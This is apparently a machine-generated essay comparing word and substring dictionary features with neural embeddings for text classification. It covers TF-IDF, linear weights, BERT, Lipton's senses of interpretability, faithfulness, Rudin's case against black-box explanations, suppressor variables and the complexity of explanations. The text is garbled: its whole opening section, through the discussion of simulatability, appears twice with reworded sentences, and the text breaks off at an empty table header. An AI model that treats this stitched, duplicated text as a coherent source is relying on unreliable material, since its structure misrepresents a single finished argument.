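# Word and Substring Dictionaries Versus Neural Text Classifiers: Accuracy and the Value of Transparency

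## How text becomes features, and what interpretability can mean

Text classification assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed set. A mail filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, a sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and other classifiers identify a text's topic, language or author. Most classifiers today learn from examples that people have labelled. The learning methods work on numbers, so each needs a way to turn a text into a row of numbers, called features.

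One way to turn text into features is to record which entries of a dictionary occur in it. The dictionary is a fixed list of words, phrases or shorter strings, called atoms. Another way is to have a neural network convert the text into a row of learned numbers. Supporters of dictionaries say that people can inspect the features and that dictionary classifiers lose little accuracy. In *Lightweight Conceptual Dictionary Learning for Text Classification Using Information Compression*, Wan, Alpcan and colleagues (2024) argue that although a single pixel of an image means little to a person, a single word already means something, and a neural network's hidden layers obscure that meaning.

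### Counting words

The two film reviews "good film, not dull" and "dull film, dull cast" together contain five different words, which can serve as the dictionary. A bag of words represents each review as a row with one column per dictionary word, and each column holds the number of times that word occurs in the review.

| | cast | dull | film | good | not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts, "good film, not dull" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
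| Counts, "dull film, dull cast" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TF-IDF, "good film, not dull" | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| TF-IDF, "dull film, dull cast" | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The TF-IDF rows (term frequency times inverse document frequency) deal with a weakness of raw counts, which is that words like "the" occur everywhere and drown out rarer words that tell more about the content. TF-IDF multiplies each count by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. In the version that scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* documents (scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning), the factor for a word t is

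idf(t) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

where n is the number of documents and df(t) is the number that contain t. "Film" and "dull" occur in both reviews, so their factor is ln(3/3) + 1 = 1. The other three words occur in one review each and get ln(3/2) + 1, about 1.41. The library then divides each row by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), which keeps long texts from getting large values merely because they are long.

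Real tables are much wider. By scikit-learn's estimate, 10,000 short texts such as emails contain roughly 100,000 different words. Each email uses only 100 to 1,000 of them, so more than 99% of the cells are zero.

These rows don't record word order, so "Dull film, not good" and "good film, not dull" have exactly the same row. The usual fix is to add n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, to the dictionary. With two-word runs included, the rows differ because the first review contains "not good" and the second contains "not dull". This also makes the dictionary larger. In the documentation's example of four short sentences, adding two-word runs increases it from 9 columns to 21.

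### Adding up weights

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and compares the sum with a threshold. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write this sum as z = w·x + b in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. Logistic regression then passes z through the function 1/(1 + e^−z) to get a probability.

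Suppose training on many labelled reviews produced these invented weights: good +2.0, dull −1.5, not −0.3, cast +0.1, film 0, and a bias of +0.2. Using raw word counts, "good film, not dull" scores 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a 60% probability of a favourable review. "Dull film, dull cast" scores −3.0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −2.7, or about 6%. Anyone with the weights can redo this calculation on paper.

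They can also see where the classifier goes wrong. "Dull film, not good" also scores 0.4, so the classifier labels it favourable. If the dictionary also held "not good" with a weight of −3.0 and "not dull" with +1.0, this text would score −2.6 and the earlier one 1.4, and both labels would be right.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, uses this combination of TF-IDF and linear classifiers because it yields one number per token (roughly a word). The audit also notes that the combination loses word order beyond short n-grams and can't generalise from one word to another. A weight for "dull" doesn't affect the score of a review that only calls the film "tedious". If "tedious" never occurred in the training texts, it has no feature column and the classifier ignores it.

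### Embeddings and neural classifiers

An embedding replaces the long row of counts with a short row of learned numbers, called a vector. The chapter *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual length as 50 to 1,000 numbers and explains one method for learning them, word2vec. The method gives every word a random vector, then adjusts the vectors as it goes through a large body of text. When "apricot" appears near "jam", it shifts their vectors to raise their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It also shifts the vectors of "apricot" and randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy", to lower their dot products. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and nobody has to label the text.

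With three invented coordinates per word, "film" might be (0.1, 0.8, −0.3) and "cast" (0.1, 0.6, −0.1), close together because the two words turn up in the same kind of sentence. Let "good" be (0.6, −0.2, 0.5), "not" (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4) and "dull" (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6). The simplest embedding of a whole text is the average over its words, which gives (0.00, 0.15, 0.30) for "good film, not dull" and (−0.20, 0.30, 0.20) for "dull film, dull cast". Nobody can say what the 0.30 stands for. What the vectors offer in exchange is that "tedious" would probably lie close to "dull", so a classifier trained on reviews with one of them has something to go on when it meets the other. (A plain average still loses word order, just as the counts do.)

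*BERT*, a widely used neural network, recomputes each word's vector from the words around it, so "dull" gets different numbers after "not" than after "very". *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes the training. Pretraining hides 15% of the tokens in a text and adjusts the network until it can restore them from the words on both sides. To make a classifier, engineers attach a linear layer to one summary vector and train the whole network further on labelled texts. The last step is thus the same weighted sum as in the film example, but the quantities it adds have no names, and millions of weights helped produce them.

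The two camps are less distinct than they used to be. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) reviews methods that assign each coordinate of an embedding a role, such as measuring the text's similarity to one chosen reference sentence. "Embedding" below means the ordinary kind, whose coordinates have no assigned role.

### Where a dictionary comes from

Experts can write the list of features by hand. In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin work through a sentiment classifier with six features, two of which count words from hand-made lists of positive words ("great", "nice", "enjoyable") and negative ones. Their sample review has three positive words, weighted +2.5 each, and two negative words, weighted −5.0 each, so together these features lower the score by 2.5. A third feature records whether the word "no" occurs, and it lowers the score by another 1.2 because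 the critic wrote "virtually no surprises". Pronouns and the length of the review raise the total to 0.83, which gives a 70% probability that the review is favourable. Jurafsky and Martin warn that hand-written rules are fragile when situations or data change, and that people find it hard to foresee how features interact.

More often, a program builds the dictionary from the training texts, taking every word or n-gram that appears, or only those above some frequency. This requires no prior knowledge of the subject, but the dictionary also includes names, typing errors and bits of formatting from the texts.

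An algorithm can also look for recurring strings regardless of word boundaries. Wan and colleagues get these strings from a data compression method. Features smaller than a word work better for rare and misspelled forms, but they are harder to interpret. For example, "where" contains the three-letter string "her", so a person who finds "her" in a list of weights cannot tell whether it came from the pronoun.

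Word counts can become unreadable. To save memory, some programs use a hash function to turn each word into a column number, and keep no record of which word went to which column. scikit-learn offers this option, which comes "at the expense of inspectability", according to its documentation. The classifier can still be linear, but its weights apply to columns that aren't labeled with words.

In what follows, a dictionary is a list of strings, but the phrase "dictionary learning" has a wider use. In signal and image processing, it covers any method that learns a set of building blocks and describes each item as a combination of a few of them. Interpretability researchers use it for finding features inside neural networks with tools such as sparse autoencoders. These features are patterns in a network's internal numbers, and somebody still has to work out what each one means.

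### Four senses of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers call their models interpretable without defining the term, and he asked that any such claim specify a definition. The senses he distinguished are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, sorts its models by three of them.

People who praise word features usually have *decomposability* in mind, which means that a person can state the meaning of each input, weight and step of the calculation. The film classifier is decomposable, since −1.5 is the weight of the word "dull". But what a weight means depends on the model's other features. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can get a positive or a negative weight in a model of flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, adding "not dull"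 to the dictionary and retraining the film classifier will probably change the weight of "dull", even though the word's meaning stays the same.

*Simulatability* is a stricter standard. In Lipton's version, a person must be able to take the input and the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Experiments usually test how well a person predicts the model's output on a new text, which is easier to measure. A linear model with 100,000 weights fails Lipton's standard, and he concludes that linear models are not inherently interpretable, because a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that a large decision tree can require little work for a single prediction. I think this point matters more for text than his conclusion suggests.

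## How text becomes features, and what interpretability can mean

Text classification assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed set. A mail filter labels messages as spam or not spam, a sentiment classifier labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and other classifiers identify a text's topic, language or author. Most classifiers today learn from examples that people have labelled. The learning methods work on numbers, so each needs a way to turn a text into a row of numbers, called features.

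One way to turn text into features is to keep a dictionary, a fixed list of words, phrases or shorter strings (its atoms), and record which of them occur in the text. Another is to have a neural network turn the text into a row of learned numbers. Supporters of dictionaries say that people can inspect the features and that accuracy is only slightly lower. In *Lightweight Conceptual Dictionary Learning for Text Classification Using Information Compression*, Wan, Alpcan and colleagues (2024) argue that a single word already means something to a person, while a single pixel in an image means little, and that the hidden layers of a neural network keep people from seeing the word's meaning.

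### Counting words

Two short film reviews, "good film, not dull" and "dull film, dull cast", together contain five different words, which can serve as the dictionary. A bag of words represents each review as a row with one column per dictionary word, holding the number of times that word occurs in the review.

| | cast | dull | film | good | not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts, "good film, not dull" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
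| Counts, "dull film, dull cast" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TF-IDF, "good film, not dull" | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| TF-IDF, "dull film, dull cast" | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The TF-IDF rows (term frequency times inverse document frequency) deal with a weakness of raw counts: words like "the" occur everywhere and drown out rarer words that tell more about the content. TF-IDF multiplies each count by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. In the version that scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* documents (scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning), the factor for a word t is

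idf(t) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

where n is the number of documents and df(t) is the number that contain t. "Film" and "dull" occur in both reviews, so their factor is ln(3/3) + 1 = 1. The other three words occur in one review each and get ln(3/2) + 1, about 1.41. The library then divides each row by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that long texts do not get large values merely for being long.

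Real tables are much wider. By scikit-learn's estimate, 10,000 short texts such as emails contain roughly 100,000 different words, and each text uses only 100 to 1,000 of them. Typically more than 99% of the cells are zero.

None of these representations keep word order, so "Dull film, not good" has the same row as "good film, not dull". The usual fix is to add n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, to the dictionary. With two-word runs included, the rows differ because one review contains "not good" and the other "not dull". The dictionary also gets bigger. In the documentation's example of four short sentences, adding two-word runs increases it from 9 columns to 21.

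### Adding up weights

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and compares the sum with a threshold. In their textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write the sum as z = w·x + b. Logistic regression converts z to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^−z).

Suppose training has produced these (invented) weights: good +2.0, dull −1.5, not −0.3, cast +0.1, film 0, and a bias of +0.2. Using raw word counts, "good film, not dull" scores 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% probability of a favourable review. "Dull film, dull cast" scores −3.0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −2.7, or about 6%. Anyone who has the weights can redo these calculations on paper.

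They can also see where it goes wrong. "Dull film, not good" also scores 0.4, so it gets the label "favourable". If the dictionary also included "not good" with a weight of −3.0 and "not dull" with +1.0, the scores would be −2.6 and 1.4, and both labels would be right.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, uses TF-IDF with linear classifiers partly because this yields a single weight per token (roughly, per word). According to the audit, this approach loses word order beyond short n-grams and can't generalise from one word to another. For example, the weight for "dull" doesn't affect the score of a review that calls the film "tedious" instead. If "tedious" never occurred in the training texts, it isn't a feature and has no effect on the score.

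### Embeddings and neural classifiers

An embedding replaces the long row of counts with a short row of learned numbers, usually 50 to 1,000 of them (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Embeddings*). Word2vec, one method the chapter explains, starts by giving every word a random vector and then works through a large body of text. Wherever "apricot" appears near "jam", it adjusts the two vectors to raise their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It also pairs "apricot" with words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy", and adjusts those vectors to lower their dot product. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, without anyone having to label the text.

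With three invented coordinates per word, "film" might be (0.1, 0.8, −0.3) and "cast" (0.1, 0.6, −0.1), close together because the two words turn up in the same kind of sentence. Let "good" be (0.6, −0.2, 0.5), "not" (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4) and "dull" (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6). The simplest embedding of a whole text is the average over its words, which gives (0.00, 0.15, 0.30) for "good film, not dull" and (−0.20, 0.30, 0.20) for "dull film, dull cast". Nobody can say what the 0.30 stands for. In exchange, "tedious" would probably lie close to "dull", so training on reviews that contain one of them helps with reviews that contain the other. (A plain average still loses word order, just as the counts do.)

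A neural classifier does more than average word vectors. BERT, a widely used network, computes each word's vector from its context, so "dull" gets a different vector after "not" than after "very". *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes the training. Pretraining hides 15% of the tokens and trains the network to restore them from the words on both sides. To make a classifier, engineers attach a linear layer to one summary vector and train the whole network further on labelled texts. The last step is therefore the same weighted sum as in the film example, but the quantities it adds have no names, and millions of weights helped produce them.

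Some text embeddings give each coordinate an assigned meaning, which ordinary embeddings do not. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) reviews a group of methods that do this, for example by having each coordinate measure the text's similarity to one chosen reference text.

### Where a dictionary comes from

Experts can write the list of features. Jurafsky and Martin describe a sentiment classifier with only six features, two of which count words from hand-made lists of positive words ("great", "nice", "enjoyable") and negative ones. Their sample review has three positive and two negative words, but the weights are +2.5 and −5.0, so the negative words outweigh the positive ones. Another feature records whether the word "no" occurs, and it lowers this review's score by 1.2 because the critic wrote "virtually no surprises". Pronouns and the length of the review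 raise the total to 0.83, which corresponds to a 70% probability that the review is favourable. Jurafsky and Martin warn that hand-written rules are fragile when situations or data change, and that features interact in ways people find hard to write down.

More often, a program builds the dictionary from the training texts, taking every word or n-gram that occurs, or only those above some frequency. This requires no prior knowledge of the subject, but the dictionary also ends up with names, typing errors and bits of formatting from the texts.

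An algorithm can also look for recurring strings, whether or not they are whole words. Wan and colleagues find theirs with a data compression method. Units smaller than a word represent rare and misspelled forms better, but they are harder to interpret. For example, "where" contains the three-letter string "her", so a person who sees "her" in a list of weights cannot tell whether it came from the pronoun.

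Word counts can become unreadable. To save memory, some programs use a hash function to turn each word into a column number and keep no record of which word went where. scikit-learn offers this option, which according to its documentation comes "at the expense of inspectability". The classifier can still be linear, but its weights belong to numbered columns that are no longer labeled with words.

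The phrase "dictionary learning" can be confusing because it also has a wider use. In work on images and other signals, it means learning a set of building blocks and describing each item as a combination of a few of them. Interpretability researchers also use it for finding features inside neural networks with tools such as sparse autoencoders. These features are patterns in a network's internal numbers, and somebody still has to work out what each one means.

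### Four senses of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers call their models interpretable without defining the term, and asked that any such claim include a definition. His distinctions are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by three of them, simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

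People who praise word features usually have decomposability in mind, which means that a person can state the meaning of each input, weight and step of the calculation. The film classifier is decomposable in this sense, since −1.5 is the weight of the word "dull". But the meaning of a weight depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can have a positive or a negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, adding "not dull" to the dictionary and retraining the film classifier will probably change the weight of "dull".

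Simulatability is a more demanding standard. In Lipton's strict version, a person can take the input and the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Experiments tend to measure how well a person predicts the model's output on a new text, which is easier to test. A linear model with 100,000 weights fails the strict version, and Lipton does not accept that linear models are intrinsically interpretable, since a big enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. But he also notes that a large decision tree can need little computation for a single prediction. The same is true of models that use word counts. An email with 300 different words needs only 300 of the 100,000 weights, and the film reviews need four or fewer. A person can therefore check one decision using a printed table of weights, even if the table is far too long to memorize.

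Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, and Lipton points out that deep networks have no comparable guarantee. Such a guarantee is useful to an auditor who has to reproduce a result. Algorithmic transparency does not require readable features, so the classifier with hashed columns has it in full.

Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a classifier after training. LIME, for instance, varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. It works on any classifier and doesn't reduce accuracy, but the small model only approximates the large one. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count a method as intrinsic only if its readable parts are part of the computation, so that changing one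 of them directly changes the output. Word weights in a transparent model meet this criterion, unlike the weights LIME produces. Still, a list of 100,000 weights explains very little to someone whose email went missing, so somebody has to select and present the part of the model that bears on a given decision, as *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explainable AI, points out.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, although the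 highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. So users' success is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who takes it to be the model's real grounds for a reoffending score.

Later papers tighten the definition. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates explanations that only reproduce the model's outputs from those whose internal steps also match the model's. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes testing explanations by altering the input. An explanation's scores must predict the effect within a stated tolerance, and the alterations must be of a kind that training covered.

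On raw counts, the film classifier meets the prediction half of this exactly: "good" contributed +2.0, and deleting it lowers the score by 2.0. With TF-IDF, the match is no longer exact. Deleting "good" from "good film, not dull" shortens the row, so the library rescales it and the value of "dull" rises from 0.41 to 0.50. The score therefore changes by something other than the contribution of "good". A list of the ten heaviest words also leaves out all the others. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their cautionary example is attention weights, numbers inside a network that several papers treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them.

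### What accuracy costs and what reading buys

A classifier may lose some accuracy when it uses a representation people can read. Jurafsky and Martin write that dense vectors work better than sparse ones "in every NLP task" (NLP is natural language processing). *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* maintains that linear models with sparse word features remain strong for sorting texts by topic and lose little accuracy. Both claims can be true if dense vectors are only slightly better. In *Baszta* (2026), which builds a safety classifier for Polish, TF-IDF with logistic regression reached a macro-averaged score of 0.868 on validation data, against 0.911 for a fine-tuned neural network. Both did far worse on texts from a different source, scoring 0.462 and 0.496 respectively.

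A readable representation may also let people do things they otherwise could not, such as predict the classifier's output, spot a feature that should not be there, delete it, or contest a decision. The definitions guarantee none of this, and *GFGE* says that benefit to users needs its own evaluation. A fair evaluation would compare a list of word weights with a neural classifier that has a post-hoc explanation, because that is often the alternative and people can read the explanation too.

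## Theoretical arguments about whether words are more transparent than embeddings

Each weight in a word list belongs to a word that people know, while the coordinates of an embedding have no names and are hard to name, because rotating the embeddings and the classifier's weights together changes the coordinates but not the scores. Suppose a text has the embedding (0.3, 0.4) and a linear classifier has the weights (2, 1). The score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. If we rotate both by 90 degrees, the embedding becomes (−0.4, 0.3), the weights become (−1, 2), and the score is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 again. The same holds for every text and every angle. Word2vec learns from dot products, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the training text does not determine what the first coordinate measures. One could rotate a table of word counts too, but nobody has a reason to, because its columns already have names.

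Another advantage of linear classifiers is that a complete list of each word's contribution accounts exactly for the score. Wan and colleagues go further and call every step of their dictionary method "white-box", from building the list of strings to the final classifier.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Neural classifiers need a separate method to explain them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should instead use models they can read for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the first model would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. For example, if the two models agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are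 wrong.

Even perfect agreement on the outputs would not show that a second model explains the first, because the two may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the linear model could give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it.

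*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) supports her worry. The researchers trained pairs of BERT-type classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. The researchers then used four post-hoc methods to rank the words of each text by importance for each classifier, and measured the overlap between the top quarters of the two rankings as the number of words in both divided by the number in either. Averaged over four datasets and four types of network, the overlap was 56% to 68%, depending on the method. For three of the methods, this was hardly higher than the overlap with a network whose final layers had random weights. For the fourth, SHAP, it was 65% against 29%. Only the final layers of the comparison network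 were randomized, so its other layers may account for some of the overlap. Even so, two classifiers that behave almost identically could produce noticeably different lists of words to explain the same review's label.

Rudin's dilemma has a gap because it depends on the assumption that an explanation must stand in for the whole model. The statement "as long as this review contains 'good', no change to its other words can make the classifier call it unfavourable" leaves out most of the classifier but can still be exactly true. Such statements also exist for neural networks, but they are difficult to compute (discussed below).

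It is also unclear how far her recommendation applies to word counts. Her claim that readable models are about as accurate as black boxes is mainly about structured data "with meaningful features". One of her own projects, which predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, did start partly from free text in trouble tickets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. The most accurate predictors were sparse models, which used few features. She values sparsity because people can handle about seven items at once, and her example scoring system has five. A bag of words with 100,000 columns has meaningful features, but far more than people can handle at once.

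Training can include a penalty that sets most weights to zero, but finding the best small model is harder. Rudin describes an algorithm that finds optimal scoring systems with whole-number points. It can handle any number of training examples but only "a moderate number of variables", and a dictionary of all the words in a set of emails has far more.

Lipton doubts that linear models are inherently interpretable, and adds that they often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of neural networks. These networks can work on nearly raw input, which for text means readable words. So a fair comparison would use the features a linear classifier needs to do well, not just single words.

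### Negation

Suppose a classifier has to label four very short reviews, calling "good" and "not bad" favourable and "bad" and "not good" unfavourable. Let g, b and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", let c be the bias, and let a score above zero mean "favourable". The classifier then has to meet four conditions:

- "good": g + c > 0
- "not good": g + n + c < 0
- "bad": b + c < 0
- "not bad": b + n + c > 0

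The second condition requires n to be less than −(g + c), which is negative because of the first. The fourth requires n to be greater than −(b + c), which is positive because of the third. So the weight of "not" would have to be both negative and positive. More training data can't help, and neither can a different threshold, since c already allows for any threshold. TF-IDF doesn't help either if "good" and "bad" occur in the same number of documents, because "good" and "bad" then require g > b, while the two negated reviews require g < b.

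Replacing the words with embeddings does not by itself resolve this contradiction. If a text's embedding is the average of its word vectors, a linear classifier still effectively gives each word a single number (the dot product of the word's vector and the classifier's weights) and averages these numbers. A network such as BERT avoids the contradiction because it adjusts each word's vector based on the other words before combining the vectors.

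Two-word atoms also solve the problem, as they did for the film classifier. With a bias of 0 and weights of +2 for "good", −2 for "bad", 0 for "not", −3 for "not good" and +3 for "not bad", the four reviews in the list score 2, −1, −2 and 1. But each two-word atom matches only one exact phrase. "Not a good film" doesn't contain "not good", so it needs a three-word atom or a dictionary that skips over words. Every adjective also needs its own negated atom, and enough training examples to learn a weight for it.

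A dictionary of 100,000 words allows 10 billion two-word runs. Far fewer occur, because a 300-word text contains only 299 of them, but 10,000 such texts could still add almost 3 million columns. Many of these runs will appear in only one text, which is not enough to learn a reliable weight. With these runs included, a person checking the label of one 300-word email may have to look up 599 weights instead of 300.

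Individual weights also become less informative. "Good" still has a weight of +2, but deleting it from "not good" raises the score by 1, because the deletion also removes the atom "not good". Someone who looks up only "good" in the list will wrongly expect the deletion to lower the score.

### Words with several senses

The same algebra applies to words whose sentiment depends on their subject. "Unpredictable" is usually praise for a plot but criticism of a car's steering. Suppose a classifier for reviews of all kinds should score "unpredictable plot" and "predictable steering" as positive, and "predictable plot" and "unpredictable steering" as negative. The plot phrases require "unpredictable" to have a higher weight than "predictable", and the steering phrases require the opposite, so no set of single-word weights can classify all four correctly. Two-word atoms again help, and "unpredictable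 plot" is easier to interpret than "unpredictable" alone. Restricting the classifier to film reviews would also help.

Other words have unrelated meanings. "Cast" is a group of actors in one review and a verb in the next, but the classifier has only one weight for both. That weight is a compromise that depends on how often each sense occurs in the training texts and with which labels. A person who reads "cast +0.1" in a list can't see how each sense contributed. Wan and colleagues' claim that a word has "a straightforward conceptual meaning" is truer of a word in a sentence than of an entry in a dictionary. BERT can give the two senses of "cast" different vectors, but nobody can say what the individual coordinates mean.

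### Weights on words that carry no information

A word can even get a substantial weight when it is unrelated to the label. Suppose that all film reviews use "terrible" once per hundred words, since good films also contain terrible storms and secrets, and that unfavourable reviews use it two more times per hundred words. Every review uses "the" five times per hundred words.

| Review | Length in words | "terrible" | "the" | "terrible" − 0.2 × "the" |
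| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable, short | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, short | 100 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Favourable, long | 400 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, long | 400 | 6 | 20 | 2 |

The long favourable review contains "terrible" more often than the short unfavourable one, so counting that word is not enough to sort these reviews. The rule in the last column classifies all four correctly. If "terrible" has a weight of 1, any linear rule that does so must give "the" a weight between −1/3 and −1/15. Yet "the" occurs 12.5 times on average in both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so it carries no information about the label. Its weight only subtracts the effect of length. A reader who saw this negative weight might well conclude that "the" is a sign of a favourable review.

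Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The example adapts one from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), in which one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, giving both equally large weights. In another of the paper's examples, the uninformative sensor gets twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. The informative sensor alone correlates 0.83 with the correct label and the uninformative one 0.04, but the two combined correlate 0.92. The size and sign of a weight therefore don't reliably show how a feature relates to the label.

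*cc-Shapley* (2026) links suppressors to collider bias. The count of "terrible" in a review depends on both the reviewer's opinion and the review's length, so once that count is known, length becomes informative about the opinion. A review with four uses of "terrible" is favourable if it has twenty uses of "the" and unfavourable if it has ten.

Dividing every count by the length of the text would remove this suppressor, and the rescaling in TF-IDF has a similar effect. Other suppressors are harder to anticipate. For example, a classifier might give "horror" a positive weight to offset the negative weights of "blood" and "scream", which are bad signs in reviews of comedies but normal in reviews of horror films.

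Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, direct this argument at the distinction between interpretable and merely explained models. They write that people can't interpret a model unambiguously, however simple it is, without knowing how its training data came about. Sparsity reduces the number of features to investigate, but the remaining features may include a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) goes further, stating that such examples refute the notion that linear models are easy to interpret, for which it cites Rudin among others.

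Rudin distinguishes between understanding how a model works and understanding how the world works, and her argument is about the model. Suppressors don't refute that argument, because the weight correctly describes what the classifier does, which is subtract 0.2 for every "the". They do undermine inferences from a word's weight to what the texts are like, and people often read weights to make such inferences, for instance to learn which words are typical of fake news.

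They also make it harder to tell whether a classifier is unfair. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict job performance, or to cancel the attribute's influence on other features. If a CV classifier gives the word "she" a weight, the weight doesn't show which.

Neural networks with post-hoc explanations have the same problem. According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other popular methods also assign importance to suppressors. Tests that delete a feature and measure the loss of accuracy don't reveal the mistake. Without "the", the classifier in the table would make errors, so "the" would score as important.

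For linear models, the 2013 neuroimaging paper proposes reporting how each feature varies together with the classifier's output (their covariance) instead of the weights. In the table, the covariance is 1 for "terrible" and exactly 0 for "the". But the covariances don't show how the classifier computes its output. If "awful" tends to occur in the same reviews as "terrible", it gets a positive covariance even if its weight is zero. A person who wants to know both what the classifier does and which words go with its output needs both the weights and the covariances. The weights alone would be enough only if the features were uncorrelated, but words in real texts are correlated.

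### Words that occur together

Suppose "special" and "effects" always appear together in the training reviews, and never more than once per review. A classifier can give them the weights 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3, and the scores on the training reviews will be the same, because only the sum of the two weights matters. But a reader would conclude from the first pair that "effects" counts in a film's favour, from the second that it makes no difference, and from the third that it counts against the film. The three classifiers would also give different scores to a new review that contained "effects" without "special", as in "sound effects".

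If two columns are identical, weights of 1 and 1 give the same predictions as 2 and 0. The usual penalty on squared weights favours 1 and 1, so the choice depends on a training setting as well as on the data. When one column duplicates another, Lipton's point that linear models provably converge to a unique solution holds only with a penalty. Words in real text rarely duplicate each other exactly, but many are close to interchangeable. Zafar and colleagues suggest that this redundancy is one reason the word rankings for their networks were unstable. If five words in a review praise the film, many different rankings are defensible. A linear classifier has the advantage that repeating the training with the same data and the usual penalty gives the same weights.

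Rudin is more hopeful. She argues that when many different models are about equally accurate (she calls them a Rashomon set), at least one is probably simple, and experts can choose the one they find readable. For "special effects" they would presumably choose 1 and 1 over 5 and −3. That choice is sensible, but it relies on the experts' outside knowledge of how reviewers write, because the training data do not support it any better than the alternative.

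### The cost of computing an explanation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about a single decision. Each input feature is either present or absent, which suits a dictionary. One question is how to find the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the fewest features that guarantee the label regardless of the others.

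The film classifier (good +2.0, dull −1.5, not −0.3, cast +0.1, film 0, bias +0.2) labels the review "good film, not dull" favourable. To find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear classifier's label, a program ranks the features by how strongly they support the label, keeps the first, and assumes that all the others take the values least favourable to the label. Here it keeps "good". In the worst case, the review also contains "dull" and "not" but lacks "cast", and it still scores 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, so "good" is sufficient. If it weren't, the program would keep the second feature as well, and so on. The classifier therefore handles negation badly, because it labels any review containing "good" favourable, even one that says "not good".

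A neural network does not allow such a ranking, because the effect of one word can depend on all the others. Even with only 20 other words in the dictionary, there are about a million combinations to check. The table gives the results for this question and three others.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
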